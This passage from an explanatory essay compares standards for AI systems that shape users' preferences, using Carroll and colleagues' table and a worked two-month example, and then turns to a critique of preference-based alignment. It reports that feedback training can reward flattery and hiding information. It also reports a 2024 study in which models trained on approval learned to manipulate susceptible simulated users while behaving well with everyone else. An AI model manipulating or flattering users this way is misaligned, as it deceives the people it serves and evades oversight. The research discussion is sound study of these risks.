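Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what such a system should aim at. Some need a baseline, so suppose that without the assistant, the user's values would have stayed at 5 and 3 and each month would have been worth 0. The table applies the standards to a two-month plan.

| Standard | Values that judge the plan | Advice | Main objection |
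|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds in each month | Companionship | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Companionship | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Brevity | Can lock in old values or leave her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held without the assistant | Brevity | Gives up on helping her values improve |
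| Constrained real-time | Those she holds each month, but the plan may not alter how they develop | Brevity | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, looking one step ahead | Brevity | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Either, or a mixture | Often permits only doing nothing |

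A system judged by a person's initial values may still have to change those values in order to satisfy them, even though the new values will not count. The researchers show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but they will hate it if they become one. A system that serves the original ambition would push them into poetry and keep them there, miserable, because it would ignore their later objections.

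Judging by final values has the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after reading it. Such training can reward a model for flattering people or hiding information from them. Short-sighted systems are not safe either, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later.

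ParetoUD is one of two standards that the researchers devised. A plan qualifies only if it scores at least as high as having no system by every set of values the person could reach. The system then rules out any qualifying plan if another scores higher by at least one set of values and lower by none. In the example, two months of brevity score 10 by the user's original values and 4 by her changed ones, and two months of companionship score 6 and 16. All four scores are above zero, the score for having no system, and neither plan beats the other by both sets of values, so the standard allows both. This result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the baseline were instead the brief assistant she already uses, companionship would fail, because it scores 6 by her original values and brevity scores 10.

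The numbers also don't show whether a change in preferences is for the better. If the system had offered worked explanations instead of companionship, and after a month the user valued explanations at 8 and bare answers at 2, many people would call that education and be pleased, although every figure is the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their example of a man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. They also admit that the model cannot directly express a person's wishes about how her own preferences should change. The user might have said at the start that she would be glad to enjoy company more, or that she dreaded becoming dependent on a machine, but the figures 5 and 3 record neither wish.

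Their examples show that each standard can fail but don't establish how often it does. Some of the same researchers later tested whether training produces the influence that the model predicts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study reveals little about how real people's wants would change.

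### Whether preferences should come first

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues against a group of views it calls "preferentist", which treat preferences as basic. On these views, human values consist of preferences, and a good AI system is one that satisfies them. The paper argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so a score such as 8 leaves out most of the values and reasons behind it.

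This diagnosis of the toy case is persuasive. The user may have come to value companionship because talking helped her through a difficult decision, or she may have stopped phoning her friends and now have nobody else. The score is 8 either way, and the reasons distinguish the outcomes.

They propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects would negotiate. We already judge influence by role. A music teacher may change a pupil's tastes in ways that a record company's salesman may not. Slovic reports a similar argument about medicine from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who held that if a patient's preferences take shape while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct them and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient.

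Doctors, however, have had centuries to work out what their role permits, while there are no agreed standards yet for how an artificial companion may influence its user's tastes. The people who negotiate those standards will have preferences that existing products have already influenced. Reasons are also open to some of the same doubts as preferences, since Johansson and Hall's participants fluently gave reasons for choices they had never made.
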